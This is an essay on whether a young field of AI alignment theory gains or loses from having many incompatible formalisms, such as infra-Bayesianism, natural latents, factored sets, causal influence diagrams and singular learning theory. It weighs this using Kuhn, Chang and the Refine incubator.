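# Whether many incompatible formalisms help or hinder a young field of AI alignment theory

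## The field, its formalisms, and what makes two of them incompatible

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that pursue the goals people intend. Most alignment researchers run experiments on existing models. Alignment theorists, a much smaller group, work with definitions and proofs. They study the conditions under which a system far more capable than its designers would still act in the designers' interests, and what this requires of its beliefs and decisions. In one part of alignment theory, agent foundations, researchers try to describe mathematically what an agent is and how it reasons, decides and represents the world.

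*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) presents one picture of what alignment theory is for. Several agents share a universe, and some of them (the AIs) try to act in the interests of others (their users). No agent fully knows how the others behave or what they want, yet the world has to end up in a good state. On this picture, alignment is fundamentally a learning problem, and existing learning theory is probably not enough to solve it. The theory's strongest guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. This assumption easily fails when the world contains other agents as complex as the learner. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. The strategy that does well against everything in H may itself lie outside H, in which case at least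 one player's assumption about the other is false.

Other theorists start from concepts, causes or the training process, and each starting point has brought its own mathematics. A formalism is the set of mathematical objects, definitions and permitted inferences that someone uses to state a theory. A research program is a person or group pursuing a line of questions over years, usually within one formalism.

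### Six programs and their mathematics

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, is a response to Alice and Bob's trouble. Its agent holds a set of probability distributions where a Bayesian holds one, and rates each option by its lowest expected value across the set. The full theory also attaches a scale and an offset to each distribution, so that the agent still counts the value of possibilities that later observations rule out, and its plans stay consistent over time. In 2026 Kosoy and Pathak found a class of repeated-choice problems with set-valued hypotheses for which a fast learner exists. Over T rounds, the learner falls short of the best total it could have guaranteed by an amount that grows only about as fast as the square root of T. They also proved that several small extensions of the class are NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast algorithm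 exists for them. In the same year, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built what they present as the first proof-of-concept implementation, an agent for very small decision problems (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*).

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a modeller posits to explain observations. In their work on natural latents, John Wentworth and David Lorell study when two agents who posit different latent variables can still translate between them. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) calls a latent natural if it meets two conditions. The observed variables must be independent of one another once the latent is known (mediation), and each observed variable must be enough on its own to determine the latent (redundancy). The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both, at least approximately. It can be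 determined from any chunk of the gas, and once it is known, one chunk gives no further information about a distant one. The main theorem concerns two agents who agree in their predictions about two observables, and whose latents both satisfy mediation. One agent can guarantee that her latent is a function of the other's, whatever the other's turns out to be, if and only if hers is natural.

Sam Eisenstat's condensation, published in 2025, is also a theory of concepts, with a different measure of how good a concept is. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) using the analogy of an information desk. Clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with one or more questions. When a guest asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to minimise the amount of text fetched, so information common to two answers goes in a shared notebook. The notebooks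 represent latent variables, and Eisenstat proved that two nearly optimal ways of organising the same material have nearly equivalent latent variables. His *Research directions in condensation* (2026) sets out open problems and cites posts on the theory that several other people wrote that year.

Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute developed factored sets from Judea Pearl's causal graphs, in which nodes stand for variables and arrows for direct influence. Pearl's method needs someone to choose the variables beforehand. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) instead starts from a bare set of possible outcomes and looks for ways to write it as a product, much as 6 can be written as 2 times 3. The product structure then determines which variables are independent and which come earlier in time. Many of the variables definable on such a set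 are exact functions of one another, a case that factored sets can handle but Pearl's method handles badly. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) recasts the same idea in terms of random variables and compares it in detail with causal graphs.

Causal influence diagrams, which Tom Everitt and his collaborators have applied to AI safety, add nodes to Pearl's graphs for an agent's decisions and for the utility it is trying to maximise. One can then find the agent's possible incentives from the shape of the graph, without any numbers. According to *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), after one removes the links that carry no useful information, an agent can have an incentive to interfere with a variable only if a path of arrows leads from that variable to a utility node. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves complete criteria for four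 incentive concepts, including the incentive to control a variable as a means to something else.

Singular learning theory differs most from the other formalisms, since it concerns training and does not model an agent. The statistician Sumio Watanabe created it, and Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland are among those who brought it to alignment. In a neural network, many parameter settings compute the same function, so the loss (the error that training reduces) can be flat in many directions around its minimum. The theory uses algebraic geometry to measure this flatness. The volume of parameter settings whose loss lies within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient, and a small λ means a very flat minimum. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests this coefficient as one quantity that might distinguish training runs that share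 an architecture but end in different solutions, one that memorises and another that generalises.

Some of these six formalisms are connected. Shallow Review's survey of AI safety agendas groups natural latents, condensation and factored space models under one agenda, *Natural abstractions*, and *A summary of condensation* contains theorems that turn natural latents into condensations and, under some conditions, condensations into natural latents.

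### What "preparadigmatic" means

Researchers often call this field preparadigmatic. The word comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who described how sciences get started in the second chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm, as he used the term there, is a concrete achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that draws a lasting group of researchers away from competing approaches and leaves them plenty of problems to solve. Before such an achievement, a field consists of competing schools. Kuhn's examples were optics before Newton and electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of what electricity was as there were important experimenters. Some took attraction and the production of charge by friction as the basic effects and treated repulsion as a side effect. Others thought attraction and repulsion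 equally basic, and a third group started from conduction and described electricity as a fluid. Each school explained its own preferred effects well and accounted for the rest with ad hoc additions. Because writers on optics had no common ground to take for granted, each rebuilt the subject from its foundations and wrote as much in response to the other schools as about nature. In electricity, this changed when Franklin and his successors arrived at a theory that explained nearly all the known effects about equally well.

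Alignment researchers use "preparadigmatic" more loosely than Kuhn did. Dovetail, an agent foundations research group, explains it as the lack of any generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. It adds that people do broadly agree on the cluster of phenomena and problems for which they want a paradigm, so it frames many of its own research problems as a search for definitions. Kuhn's electricians had less in common, since they disagreed about which effects were basic. More important for an argument about formalisms, Dovetail's paradigm is a shared toolkit, whereas Kuhn's is a shared success from which the toolkit follows. A field could therefore adopt a single notation and still be preparadigmatic in Kuhn's sense. Kuhn softened his view in his 1969 postscript, granting that the early schools also have paradigms of a sort and that maturity changes the nature of the paradigm. On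 that later reading, a program like natural latents, with a central theorem and a set of open problems around it, is already a paradigm with few adherents.

### Three ways for two formalisms to differ

People who complain that alignment theory's formalisms are incompatible may mean any of three relations, which are easy to confuse.

Two formalisms are notational variants when they can be used to express the same facts and draw the same conclusions in different symbols. Pearl's and Garrabrant's formalisms are notational variants for two independent bits. In Pearl's, one draws a node for each bit and no arrow between them, and the missing arrow means that the probability of any pair of values is the product of the separate probabilities. In Garrabrant's, one divides the four outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11 in two ways. The partition {00, 01} against {10, 11} sorts them by the first bit, and {00,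 10} against {01, 11} sorts them by the second. Choosing one part from each partition always leaves exactly one outcome, so the two partitions factor the set, and they are independent under every probability distribution that respects the factorization. If the first bit is 1 with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.3, both formalisms give 0.18 for the outcome 11.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved the general version, that one can construct a factored space model from any causal graph so that the graph's own variables are independent in the model exactly when they meet the graph's criterion for independence, d-separation. A result of this type is a translation theorem, which turns statements in one formalism into statements in another without losing what matters.

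This holds only for the variables drawn in the graph, though. Let M be the mean of the two bits and R a noisy measurement of M. The two bits determine M, so R adds nothing about M once both bits are known. Once M is known, the bits add nothing about R. Garrabrant and colleagues show, for the general case of a mean and a noisy variable downstream of it, that no graph represents both of these facts and also the fact that R depends on the other variables. A factored space model can represent all three. A third partition of the four-outcome set, {00, 11} against {01, 10}, records whether the bits agree, and it can replace either bit in the factorization. Garrabrant's method therefore leaves open which pair of variables is fundamental, whereas a user of Pearl's method settles this before drawing the graph. So the two formalisms are variants of each other when the list of variables is fixed, but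 not when the choice of variables is itself in question.

Complementary formalisms answer different questions, and both could be right. For example, a bank might use an automated system to score loan applicants. It could use a causal influence diagram to ask whether the system has an incentive to infer an applicant's ethnicity from other information; the 2019 work on these diagrams included a similar fairness analysis. It could use natural latents to ask whether the quantity inside the system that its engineers label "reliability" corresponds to any concept a loan officer has. The answer to one question doesn't constrain the answer to the other. The two formalisms might even be used together, because *Agent Incentives* lists among its limitations that the user must already know the causal relations between the variables, and natural latents offer one account of which variables different minds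 would be expected to share.

Two formalisms can address different questions and still make incompatible assumptions. Natural latents concern concepts and infra-Bayesianism concerns decisions. But Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents assumes Bayesian agents who have arrived at the same single distribution over what they observe, and an infra-Bayesian agent in general has no single distribution. Combining the two formalisms in one theory would require a new version of the theorem for agents that hold sets of distributions.

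Rival formalisms give different answers to the same question. Consider a bet that costs 1 and pays 2.2 if a coin lands heads. A Bayesian who gives heads a probability of 0.5 expects 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1, which is more than the price, and accepts. Another agent holds every probability from 0.3 to 0.7 and judges by the worst case. Kosoy and Pathak define the value of an option x under a hypothesis h as

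v(x) = min E_P[r], taken over all distributions P that h allows for x,

where r is the reward. The payoff rises with the chance of heads, so the minimum falls at 0.3, the agent expects 0.3 × 2.2 = 0.66, and it declines. No change of symbols will reconcile the two, since one agent puts its money down and the other keeps it.

Infra-Bayesian mathematics includes the Bayesian case. If the set contains only 0.5, the minimum is the Bayesian's value, 1.1. Aryal and colleagues confirmed that their agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian when each of its sets has only one relevant member and all its uncertainty is the kind that can be averaged over. The two sides disagree about what an agent should believe when it has no good grounds for any one number, and how it should then choose. The Bayesian can point to a matching bet on tails at the same price. The cautious agent also values that bet at 0.66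 and declines it, although the two bets together cost 2 and pay 2.2 however the coin lands. The cautious side replies that the agent should evaluate whole policies. Taking both bets pays 2.2 in the worst case, so an agent that knows both are on offer takes both. The cautious side also objects that a Bayesian who guesses 0.5 when the real chance is 0.3 loses 0.34 a bet on average until experience corrects the guess.

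Each rule also has axioms behind it, as Kosoy and Pathak note, so an appeal to rationality does not decide between them. The experiments so far do not decide it either. Aryal and colleagues found that their agent had lower worst-case regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) than classical learning agents in an environment built to contain this kind of uncertainty. But the agent is designed to maximise worst-case value, so the result should matter little to someone who cares about the average.

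Rival definitions can also arise within one research program. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Everitt (2020) rejected an earlier definition of incentives for influence diagrams because it counted events that the agent could not feasibly bring about. The old and new definitions can give different answers for the same diagram, though the mathematics around them is nearly the same.

### The question

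A young field does better with few formalisms when they are only notational variants of one another. Variants do not disagree, so an extra one is useful only if it shortens proofs or makes some question easier to ask. Researchers also have to learn it, and two groups may prove the same result without realizing they have done so. A translation theorem removes much of this burden without anyone having to give up a notation.

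The field is better off with many formalisms when they are complementary, because dropping one means no longer studying the question it addresses. A shortage of theorists might force the field to drop some, but that would still be a loss. Anyone who wants to join two of the theories still has to check that their assumptions agree.

Whether a field benefits from rival formalisms depends on whether the choice between them is still open. While argument or evidence could still favour either one, it makes sense for some people to pursue each, because a field that settles early may settle on the wrong one. Once the matter is clear, further work on the rejected one is mostly waste. But apparent rivals may turn out to answer different questions. For example, a single probability may be right where an agent has good grounds for one, and a set of probabilities where it has none. In that case the field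 should keep both.

The dispute over alignment theory as a whole therefore depends on which of these relations hold between its existing programs, and on how often researchers mistake one relation for another.

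## The case that many formalisms are healthy exploration

The main argument for variety in alignment theory is that nobody yet knows which approach will work, so the field should try many, and more than it is trying now. Adam Shimi, then a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, made this argument in *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He was writing about conceptual research, in which people work out what the alignment problem is and what would count as solving it. This work produces formalisms, although much of it contains no mathematics.

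Shimi argues that no current approach appears to lead to a full solution. He expects many of them to be "productive mistakes" that later researchers can build on, but he doubts that they will be enough, especially if powerful AI arrives soon. He says many important discoveries in the history of science came from "bits of evidence revealed by many different takes and operationalizations", which someone might unify at the end, rather than from a lone genius. He also thinks the field is badly placed to produce such variety, because its few mentors guide newcomers into existing research directions.

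One critic of Shimi's position disputes the starting claim and argues that most effort should go to maturing existing approaches. The critic thinks any three or four scientifically sound approaches, applied together, would cover almost all the complexity of human values, leaving no gap that only a wholly new idea could fill. That figure is a judgement, and the critic doesn't derive it. But the critic also wants several frameworks in use at once, so both sides would keep the existing approaches and disagree about whether to add more.

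Some institutions now act on the same reasoning. In June 2026, researchers from UK AISI's alignment team and the alignment theory startup Timaeus launched a nonprofit, first called Sequent and now Resolution, that combines theory and experiment. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, described its plan as a portfolio of under-resourced research bets. Resolution says that all the bets could fail, but that if any succeeded, people would have more reason, before anyone trains a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything), to expect a good outcome. UK AISI believes that progress on alignment needs several disciplines, and the first round of its alignment grants funded 60 projects, from more than 800 applications, in mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields.

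Pursuing several formalisms can raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If six formalisms each have a 5% chance of success, and they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. With twelve, it is about 46%. This assumes that a new formalism takes no people away from the old ones, which is doubtful in so small a field. It also assumes independence, and much of the case for variety depends on whether that holds.

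### Why nobody can choose yet

Shimi also argues that the field cannot simply pick the best approach. He compares alignment to curing a disease that has not appeared yet. Scientists normally test a theory by observing the thing it describes, and engineers build something, watch it fail and fix it. But the AI systems that most worry alignment researchers do not exist yet, and there may be only one chance to get the first of them right. Researchers can experiment on present-day models and toy problems, but each time they have to argue that the result carries over to those future systems. Shimi concludes that alignment research has to borrow ways of producing knowledge wherever it can, including from philosophy and theoretical computer science.

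Shimi's discussion of Goodhart's law shows how such borrowing works. The law holds that if you optimise hard for a stand-in for your goal, the stand-in stops matching the goal. Someone who rewards himself for putting on running shoes will end up putting on shoes all day instead of running. One objection is that the law presupposes a fixed goal, while human values change. Shimi answers with a standard argument from computer science. If problem A is at least as hard as problem B, then any proof that B is hard also applies to A. Pursuing a changing goal looks at least as hard as pursuing a fixed one, so a difficulty with fixed goals should carry over to changing ones. Shimi grants that people can dispute this comparison, but critics then know which claim they have to challenge.

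This is a good argument for using many methods, but it also makes the variety harder to defend as a hedge. Hedging works if people can eventually see which option was right. If no test can separate the formalisms before the systems exist, a field could maintain ten of them for decades without learning which to use. Theorists do have one kind of evidence that does not depend on future systems, because mathematics can show that a formalism fails on its own terms. Hardness proofs like Kosoy and Pathak's can rule out a formalism that no real agent could use, but they help much less in choosing between two usable formalisms that describe future systems differently.

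### The complaint that new formalisms come too slowly

AFFINE made a more pessimistic version of the argument after its month-long *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar* in spring 2026. The organisers argued that researchers still lack adequate concepts of mind, life, values and purpose, and so have not managed to state the core problems properly. In their view, people reliably solve problems within the formalisms the field already has, but new formalisms appear at a "troublingly slow" rate, and few even aim to cover the whole field.

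The organisers blame incentives. Funding and status go to work whose value is easy to see, and most training programs expect results within months. They argue that in an unsettled field, researchers can produce such results predictably only by accepting a frame too early and doing what Kuhn called normal science, solving puzzles within an accepted framework. Newcomers who might have done foundational work therefore end up on easier sub-problems. The organisers also expect AI systems to be better at solving well-posed problems than at posing them, which they think makes the search for frames even more important.

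AFFINE supports the claim about incentives with experience, not data. UK AISI's grant process lends the claim some plausibility. The institute judged applications on feasibility and actionability, among other things, and had shortlisted applicants sharpen their execution plans and budgets. A theorist still looking for the right question would find it hard to write an execution plan. But the institute also judged innovation and selected applications from a wide range of disciplines, so the process hardly pushed everyone into one frame.

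The seminar showed how hard the habit is to break. Although the organisers had promised not to judge anyone on output, participants kept trying to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. Halfway through, according to one participant, the organisers called a mandatory meeting to say that people were concentrating far too much on producing legible output. On average, participants rated how strongly they would recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10. This is weak evidence about whether new formalisms will follow, and the organisers warn against dwelling on the numbers. They wanted people to think freely about the whole problem, which they concede they cannot measure.

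AFFINE's organisers want many people searching because nobody has yet found foundations sturdy enough for the whole subject. They hope someone will, and they do not value variety for its own sake. Shimi also allows that the field may unify in the end. On this view, a field should have many formalisms while it is searching and perhaps only one or two afterwards.

### Toleration and interaction

The philosopher Hasok Chang wants the variety to be permanent. Shimi pointed his readers to two chapters of Chang's *Is Water H2O?* (2012), so some of the historical case for variety comes from that book. In *History and Philosophy of Science in the Service of Scientific Pluralism* (2016), a lecture based on the book, Chang defines pluralism as a commitment to maintain several "systems of practice" in every field. A system of practice is a coherent set of activities carried out to achieve certain aims.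 It is broader than a formalism because it includes what people do with the mathematics and why.

His main example is nineteenth-century atomic chemistry, in which he counts at least five systems. Some chemists worked only with the weights in which substances combine. Others split substances with electric currents and explained chemical bonds as attraction between opposite charges. Amedeo Avogadro assumed that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules. Many organic chemists concentrated on classifying compounds by which atoms could replace which, and another group tried to work out the shapes of molecules.

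These systems conflicted. Avogadro obtained the formula H2O decades before chemists agreed on it, but only by supposing that two atoms of the same element could join together. Chemists of the electrical school thought this impossible, because like charges repel. If theirs had been the only system, chemists would have had no framework that allowed the idea. In the 1860s the concept of valency, roughly the number of bonds an atom can form, let chemists combine the volume, substitution and shape systems and agree on formulas. In doing so, they gave up on explaining why bonds form and break. Electrochemists kept working on that question, discovered ions, and helped found physical chemistry.

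Chang divides the benefits of pluralism into two groups. The benefits of toleration come from letting several systems exist side by side. This protects the field in case its favored theory is wrong, and Chang wants every theory with a non-negligible chance of being right to be "monitored for signs of life" as evidence comes in. Different systems can also serve different aims or cover different phenomena. He thinks even formalisms with the same empirical content can be worth keeping because each gives its own kind of understanding, and he cites five formulations of quantum mechanics. He therefore sees more value in notational variants than someone who values them only for making proofs shorter and questions easier.

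The benefits of interaction require the systems to affect one another. People can combine them for a practical purpose, as GPS engineers did with Newtonian orbits, quantum-mechanical atomic clocks and relativistic corrections. One side can use the other's results, as when Lavoisier built his theory of oxygen partly on experiments by Priestley and Cavendish, who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning bodies supposedly release. Competition also makes it harder for either side to leave a weak argument unexamined.

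The benefits of toleration and interaction require different attitudes from researchers. In *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism* (2024), Chang points out that toleration is compatible with dogmatism. Each school can believe that it alone is right, as long as none can suppress the others, and can pursue its own agenda without the endless quarrels over foundations that Kuhn saw in immature sciences. Interaction also requires researchers to regard the other systems as worth engaging with. Chang considers interaction the higher form of pluralism and the one to aspire to.

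Alignment theory gets the benefits of toleration. Its programs have their own problems and their own people, and some funders deliberately spread their money among them. The evidence for interaction is more mixed, and the clearest examples join neighbouring programs. Factored sets grew out of Pearl's causal graphs, and theorems link natural latents with condensation. Testing an infra-Bayesian agent against classical ones was a modest form of competition. People in more distant programs have some personal contact. Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth both agreed to judge work from Shimi's training program, and Kosoy and Abram Demski both taught at AFFINE's seminar. This shows that they take one another's work seriously, but it is a much weaker form of interaction than Lavoisier's use of Priestley's experiments.

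Chang's chemists also had a common body of experiments. For most of the nineteenth century, electrochemists disagreed about why a current releases oxygen at one electrode and hydrogen at another. Yet they flourished, and Chang notes that their experimental practices became relatively stable and unified during this time. Someone who doubted a rival's explanation could still use the rival's measurements. Alignment theorists share a concern about future systems and a good deal of probability theory, but they have no comparable stock of experiments on the thing they want to explain. Chang's history is therefore better evidence that a science can flourish with many theories when it has common data than when it doesn't.

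Chang's most provocative example, the phlogiston theory, is also contested. He says he became a pluralist because he could not convince himself that the theory was simply wrong, and he argues that chemists should have kept it alongside Lavoisier's. Its supporters had connected phlogiston with electricity, and he suggests that further work on it might have led to an earlier discovery of the electron. Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, replies that the theory's supporters never shared one system and that chemists had strong reasons to switch, including reasons to trust particular experimenters. Richard Kirwan, who developed perhaps the best version of the theory, abandoned it in 1791 because he knew of no decisive experiment for one of its central claims, and even Priestley accepted more and more of Lavoisier's chemistry.

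Kusch's criticism matters most to someone who wants to revive a formalism after its supporters have abandoned it. Shimi's argument requires only the weaker claim that a field should not drop approaches while the choice is still open. Kusch, who says he respects Chang's project of developing a plausible pluralism, gives no reason to reject this claim.

### An attempt to produce variety on purpose

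In 2022 Shimi tested whether a program could create the variety he wanted with Refine, an incubator loosely modelled on those for startups and meant to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own. Conjecture hosted it and the Long-Term Future Fund paid for it. Five participants took part from August to October, first in France and then in London. They spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and why it is hard to know anything about alignment, then ten weeks proposing ideas, writing them up and getting feedback. Shimi did not assign them to established researchers, because he wanted a mentor who could see merit in almost any approach and would not draw them into his own.

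Shimi reported the outcome in *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Two participants were pursuing their own research bets, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing a bet, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. Shimi scored this as 0 out of 5 against the original target, but he listed other benefits. Participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and all said they would highly recommend the program.

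Shimi blamed the failure mainly on recruitment and selection. He had advertised on websites and chat groups belonging to the effective altruism and rationalist communities, where many alignment researchers already come from, so he was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. None of the participants were British or American, four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia, but this variety evidently did not lead to a different view of the problem. Shimi also thought he should have selected harder for people who wanted to start on conceptual work at once, could endure the uncertainty of independent research, had their own ideas and changed their minds when wrong. Every participant needed to improve on at least one of these. He would also have spent more of the early weeks surveying the state of the art and attacking existing models of alignment.

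Shimi then questioned the goal of creating researchers who might find new directions. He had become "suspicious of targets that look as instrumental as this one". He thought this goal left the central question, what needs doing to solve alignment, to the next generation. That might be right if there were plenty of time or if he had no ideas himself. But he had a plan for tackling the question directly, and he thought he was worse at building the field than most people who did it. He planned no second cohort, though he still thought that reaching people of very different backgrounds was the one thing other programs might fail to do.

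Someone who had talked the result over with Shimi thought his measure was too harsh. They argued that even a program that does everything right should expect very few wholly new directions, and that variations on existing ones will be the most common kind of success. Three months was also clearly too short. Infra-Bayesianism took about six years to reach its result on fast learning. Someone else in the discussion proposed asking established researchers whether the people in the program were well on the way to promising directions. By that standard Refine might have done better, since several researchers told Shimi that the participants had a deep understanding of the problem by the end, though he also received negative feedback.

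With only five participants, a result of zero rules out little. If each had a 10% chance of arriving at a radically new agenda, the chance that none would is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With a 20% chance each, it is still 33%. The result is strong evidence only against the expectation that about half would succeed, which would give it a probability of about 3%. Refine is therefore almost no evidence about whether variety helps a field. It does suggest that variety is hard to produce, because people who want to do something different, with a mentor's encouragement, can still end up close to the approaches they know.

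### Whether different mathematics makes a different bet

The weakest step in the argument for exploration is from variety in general to variety of formalism. More attempts raise the chance of success only if they can fail for different reasons, and two theories with very different formalisms can rest on the same assumption.

For example, suppose the six bets with a 5% chance each all rely on one shared assumption. The assumption has a 25% chance of being true, and if it is true, each bet has a 20% chance of succeeding. Each bet still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 26% to about 18%. Going from six bets to twelve raises it only to about 23%, compared with 46% if the bets were independent. Adding more bets can never raise it above 25%, because there is a 75% chance that the shared assumption is false and every bet fails.

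*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this line of thought to alignment techniques. It compares how several of them might fail and recommends that researchers prefer techniques whose failures are likely to be uncorrelated with those of the leading ones. The comparison is exploratory, covers only a sample of techniques and failures, and concerns methods for making AI systems safe, not formalisms. But the advice applies to formalisms too, and it is narrower than Shimi's, since it implies that a new formalism improves the odds to the extent that it would still work if the existing ones failed.

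By this standard the six programs amount to about three separate bets. Natural latents, condensation and factored space models all describe concepts as variables with a probability distribution over them, so all three would be undermined if the concepts of advanced AI systems don't have that form. Causal influence diagrams and infra-Bayesianism both describe an agent that selects actions to maximise some quantity, so both would lose much of their use if trained systems pursue no stable goal. Singular learning theory would be unaffected by that, since it describes training, but it would fail if the local learning coefficient had little to do with whether a system is safe. This grouping is rough, and someone who doubts other assumptions more would group the programs differently. All three bets also depend on theorists finishing in time and on AI developers using the results, and adding another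 formalism makes neither more likely.

New mathematics can nevertheless change which assumptions an approach depends on, and in this field it sometimes has. Infra-Bayesianism does without realizability, so it could still work if ordinary learning theory fails because of that assumption. Factored sets could help when every causal graph starts from the wrong list of variables. But merely rewriting a fixed causal graph as a factored space model preserves any mistake the graph makes about its own variables.

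## The case that many formalisms hold the field back

Even when a formalism is a separate bet on what will work, someone has to learn it, check its proofs and work out how it bears on the others. Critics of having many formalisms make three complaints: theorems from one program are no use to people in another, most programs are too small to check their own work, and theorists redo one another's work without noticing. These are separate problems, since two large programs could each review and teach well and still have no use for each other's theorems, and a field with one formalism could still consist of groups too small to find their own mistakes. They also need different remedies. Translations between formalisms would let people use theorems from elsewhere, and a good index would reduce repetition, but only moving people between programs would make the small ones larger.

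### Results that do not accumulate

In a cumulative science, researchers use earlier results without redoing them. Critics argue that alignment theorists mostly cannot do this. A researcher can use a theorem in her own proofs only if it is about objects in her formalism or someone has translated it, and alignment theorists have proved few translations. On this view, most theorems help only the program that produced them, and anyone who starts a new program has to begin again from the definitions, as early writers on optics did in Kuhn's account.

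Suppose someone who works with influence diagrams wants to know whether an incentive she has found would still be there if the AI divided the world into different variables from hers. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem might help, since it gives the condition under which one agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of another agent's. But the theorem concerns variables that two agents posit to explain the same observations, and her diagram also contains decisions and utilities. She would have to show which nodes meet the mediation and redundancy conditions, and then that the incentive criteria still hold when she replaces one node with a function of another. She can't use the theorem until someone does this work, which is a research project in itself.

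Some people in the field have complained that it loses track of its own work. According to *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, a 2023 index of research agendas, the field had "nearly no ratchet", meaning almost nothing to hold past gains in place, and no common knowledge of what people were working on and why, which projects they had abandoned or renamed, or how the projects related to one another. Renaming was still causing confusion in 2025, when a reader of the essay *Research Reflections* thought that Garrabrant's finite factored sets were becoming "factored space models" but wasn't certain that anyone intended the change.

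The 2023 complaint covers all of alignment, most of which is experimental, and its compilers did not blame formalisms. People can drop a project without explanation whatever formalism they use. The testimony is therefore better evidence that little work accumulates than that the critics are right about the cause.

The introductions to the two later editions do not repeat the complaint. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) opens by warning that activity is not the same as progress, because someone had objected that such a long list would mislead readers into thinking the field had advanced a great deal. For *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* (2025), the compilers at Arb Research gathered about 800 links, up from about 300 the year before and 200 in 2023. They attribute the rise to searching harder as well as to growth, and a count of links measures output, not how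 much of it anyone builds on. More relevantly, they now record approaches that did not work and move inactive agendas to a "Graveyard". The annual review now supplies a small part of the missing ratchet without requiring anyone to agree on a formalism.

When one researcher entered alignment, colleagues warned that the field was preparadigmatic. In 2023 the researcher reported that the active research agendas had changed completely in five years. A forum commenter expects the field to eventually throw away more than 80% of its intellectual output, considers that close to the best case for a preparadigmatic field, and infers that outsiders will find engaging with the work deeply unattractive. The figure is a guess, but if 80% of research programs were discarded, a newcomer who could not tell good ones from bad would have to learn five, on average, to find one that lasts.

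But the same guess is a reason not to settle on one formalism now. If the field picked one of eight programs blindly, it would have a one in five chance of picking one that survives. If it kept all eight, the chance that at least one survives would be about 83% if their outcomes were independent, and never less than 20% however correlated they were.

Several of the separate programs have also built on their own earlier results. The fast infra-Bayesian learner of 2026 uses definitions from 2020, the complete incentive criteria of 2021 extend work from 2019, and factored space models recast Garrabrant's factored sets. The premise that every writer starts again from the foundations is therefore true of people who found programs, but much less so of those who join them.

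Progress within one research program does not by itself make its results usable in another. Researchers working on complementary theories may not need each other's theorems day to day, but they will if someone tries to solve the alignment problem by combining several theories, such as one of concepts and one of decisions. By then, each group may have years of proofs that depend on an assumption the other rejects, such as that an agent has a single probability distribution.

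### What translation would cost

If the problem is that theorems proved in one formalism can't be used in another, the obvious remedy is translation, and the number of translations needed depends on how the field organises the work. Translating directly between every pair of n formalisms takes n(n − 1)/2 two-way translations, so eight formalisms need 28. If one of the eight serves as a common reference, or hub, each of the others needs a translation only to and from the hub, which makes seven. For the six programs described earlier, the totals are 15 and five. The gap widens as the field grows, since a ninth formalism would add eight translations to the pairwise total and one to the hub total.

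A commenter on *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* gave a rough idea of how long it takes to understand another research program. The commenter had written about three opinionated takes on other people's technical agendas, and each took about 100 hours just to state the disagreement clearly, without resolving it. At that rate, a theorist who wanted to understand seven other programs would need 700 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. If everyone used a shared formalism as a hub, she would need to learn only that one besides her own.

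Proving a translation theorem should take much longer than stating a disagreement, since the prover has to understand both formalisms and then find the proof. If it takes ten times as long, 28 translations would take 28,000 hours, or about 15 years of one person's work, and seven would take under four years. Thirty theorists could do all 28 in half a year, but only by stopping all their other work, which they would not agree to. The factor of ten is arbitrary, but 28 translations would take four times as long as seven whatever the factor is.

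The hub has to be expressive enough, though, or translating through it will lose information. If the field chose Pearl's causal graphs, translating Garrabrant and colleagues' example of a mean and its noisy measurement into a graph would lose one of its three facts about dependence, and no later translation out of the graph could recover it. A hub in which each agent had exactly one probability distribution could not represent the cautious agent who declines the coin bet. Each translation can also add conditions. The theorem that turns condensations into natural latents holds only under certain conditions, so a result about condensations that was translated through natural latents into a third formalism would depend on those conditions and any that the second translation added.

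A very general hub could avoid these losses, but it may be too general to connect the programs. Theorists can already state all six in ordinary set-based mathematics, and this alone doesn't let anyone working on incentives use a theorem about concepts.

The figure of 28 is also a maximum. Singular learning theory and influence diagrams, for example, don't need a translation between them until someone has a question that involves both. If only five of the 28 pairs ever need translating, five direct translations take less work than seven through a hub, and nothing is lost in an intermediate step. The translation count is therefore a strong argument for a common reference only when most of the formalisms overlap.

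### Groups too small to check themselves

The argument from group size would apply even if every program were doing something different and valuable. Its premises are that a program needs some minimum number of people to referee its papers, train newcomers and notice its errors, that only people who know the formalism can do these jobs, and that a few dozen theorists spread over many programs leave most of them below the minimum. A program of two people who write everything together has no referees, and it loses half its teachers when one of them leaves.

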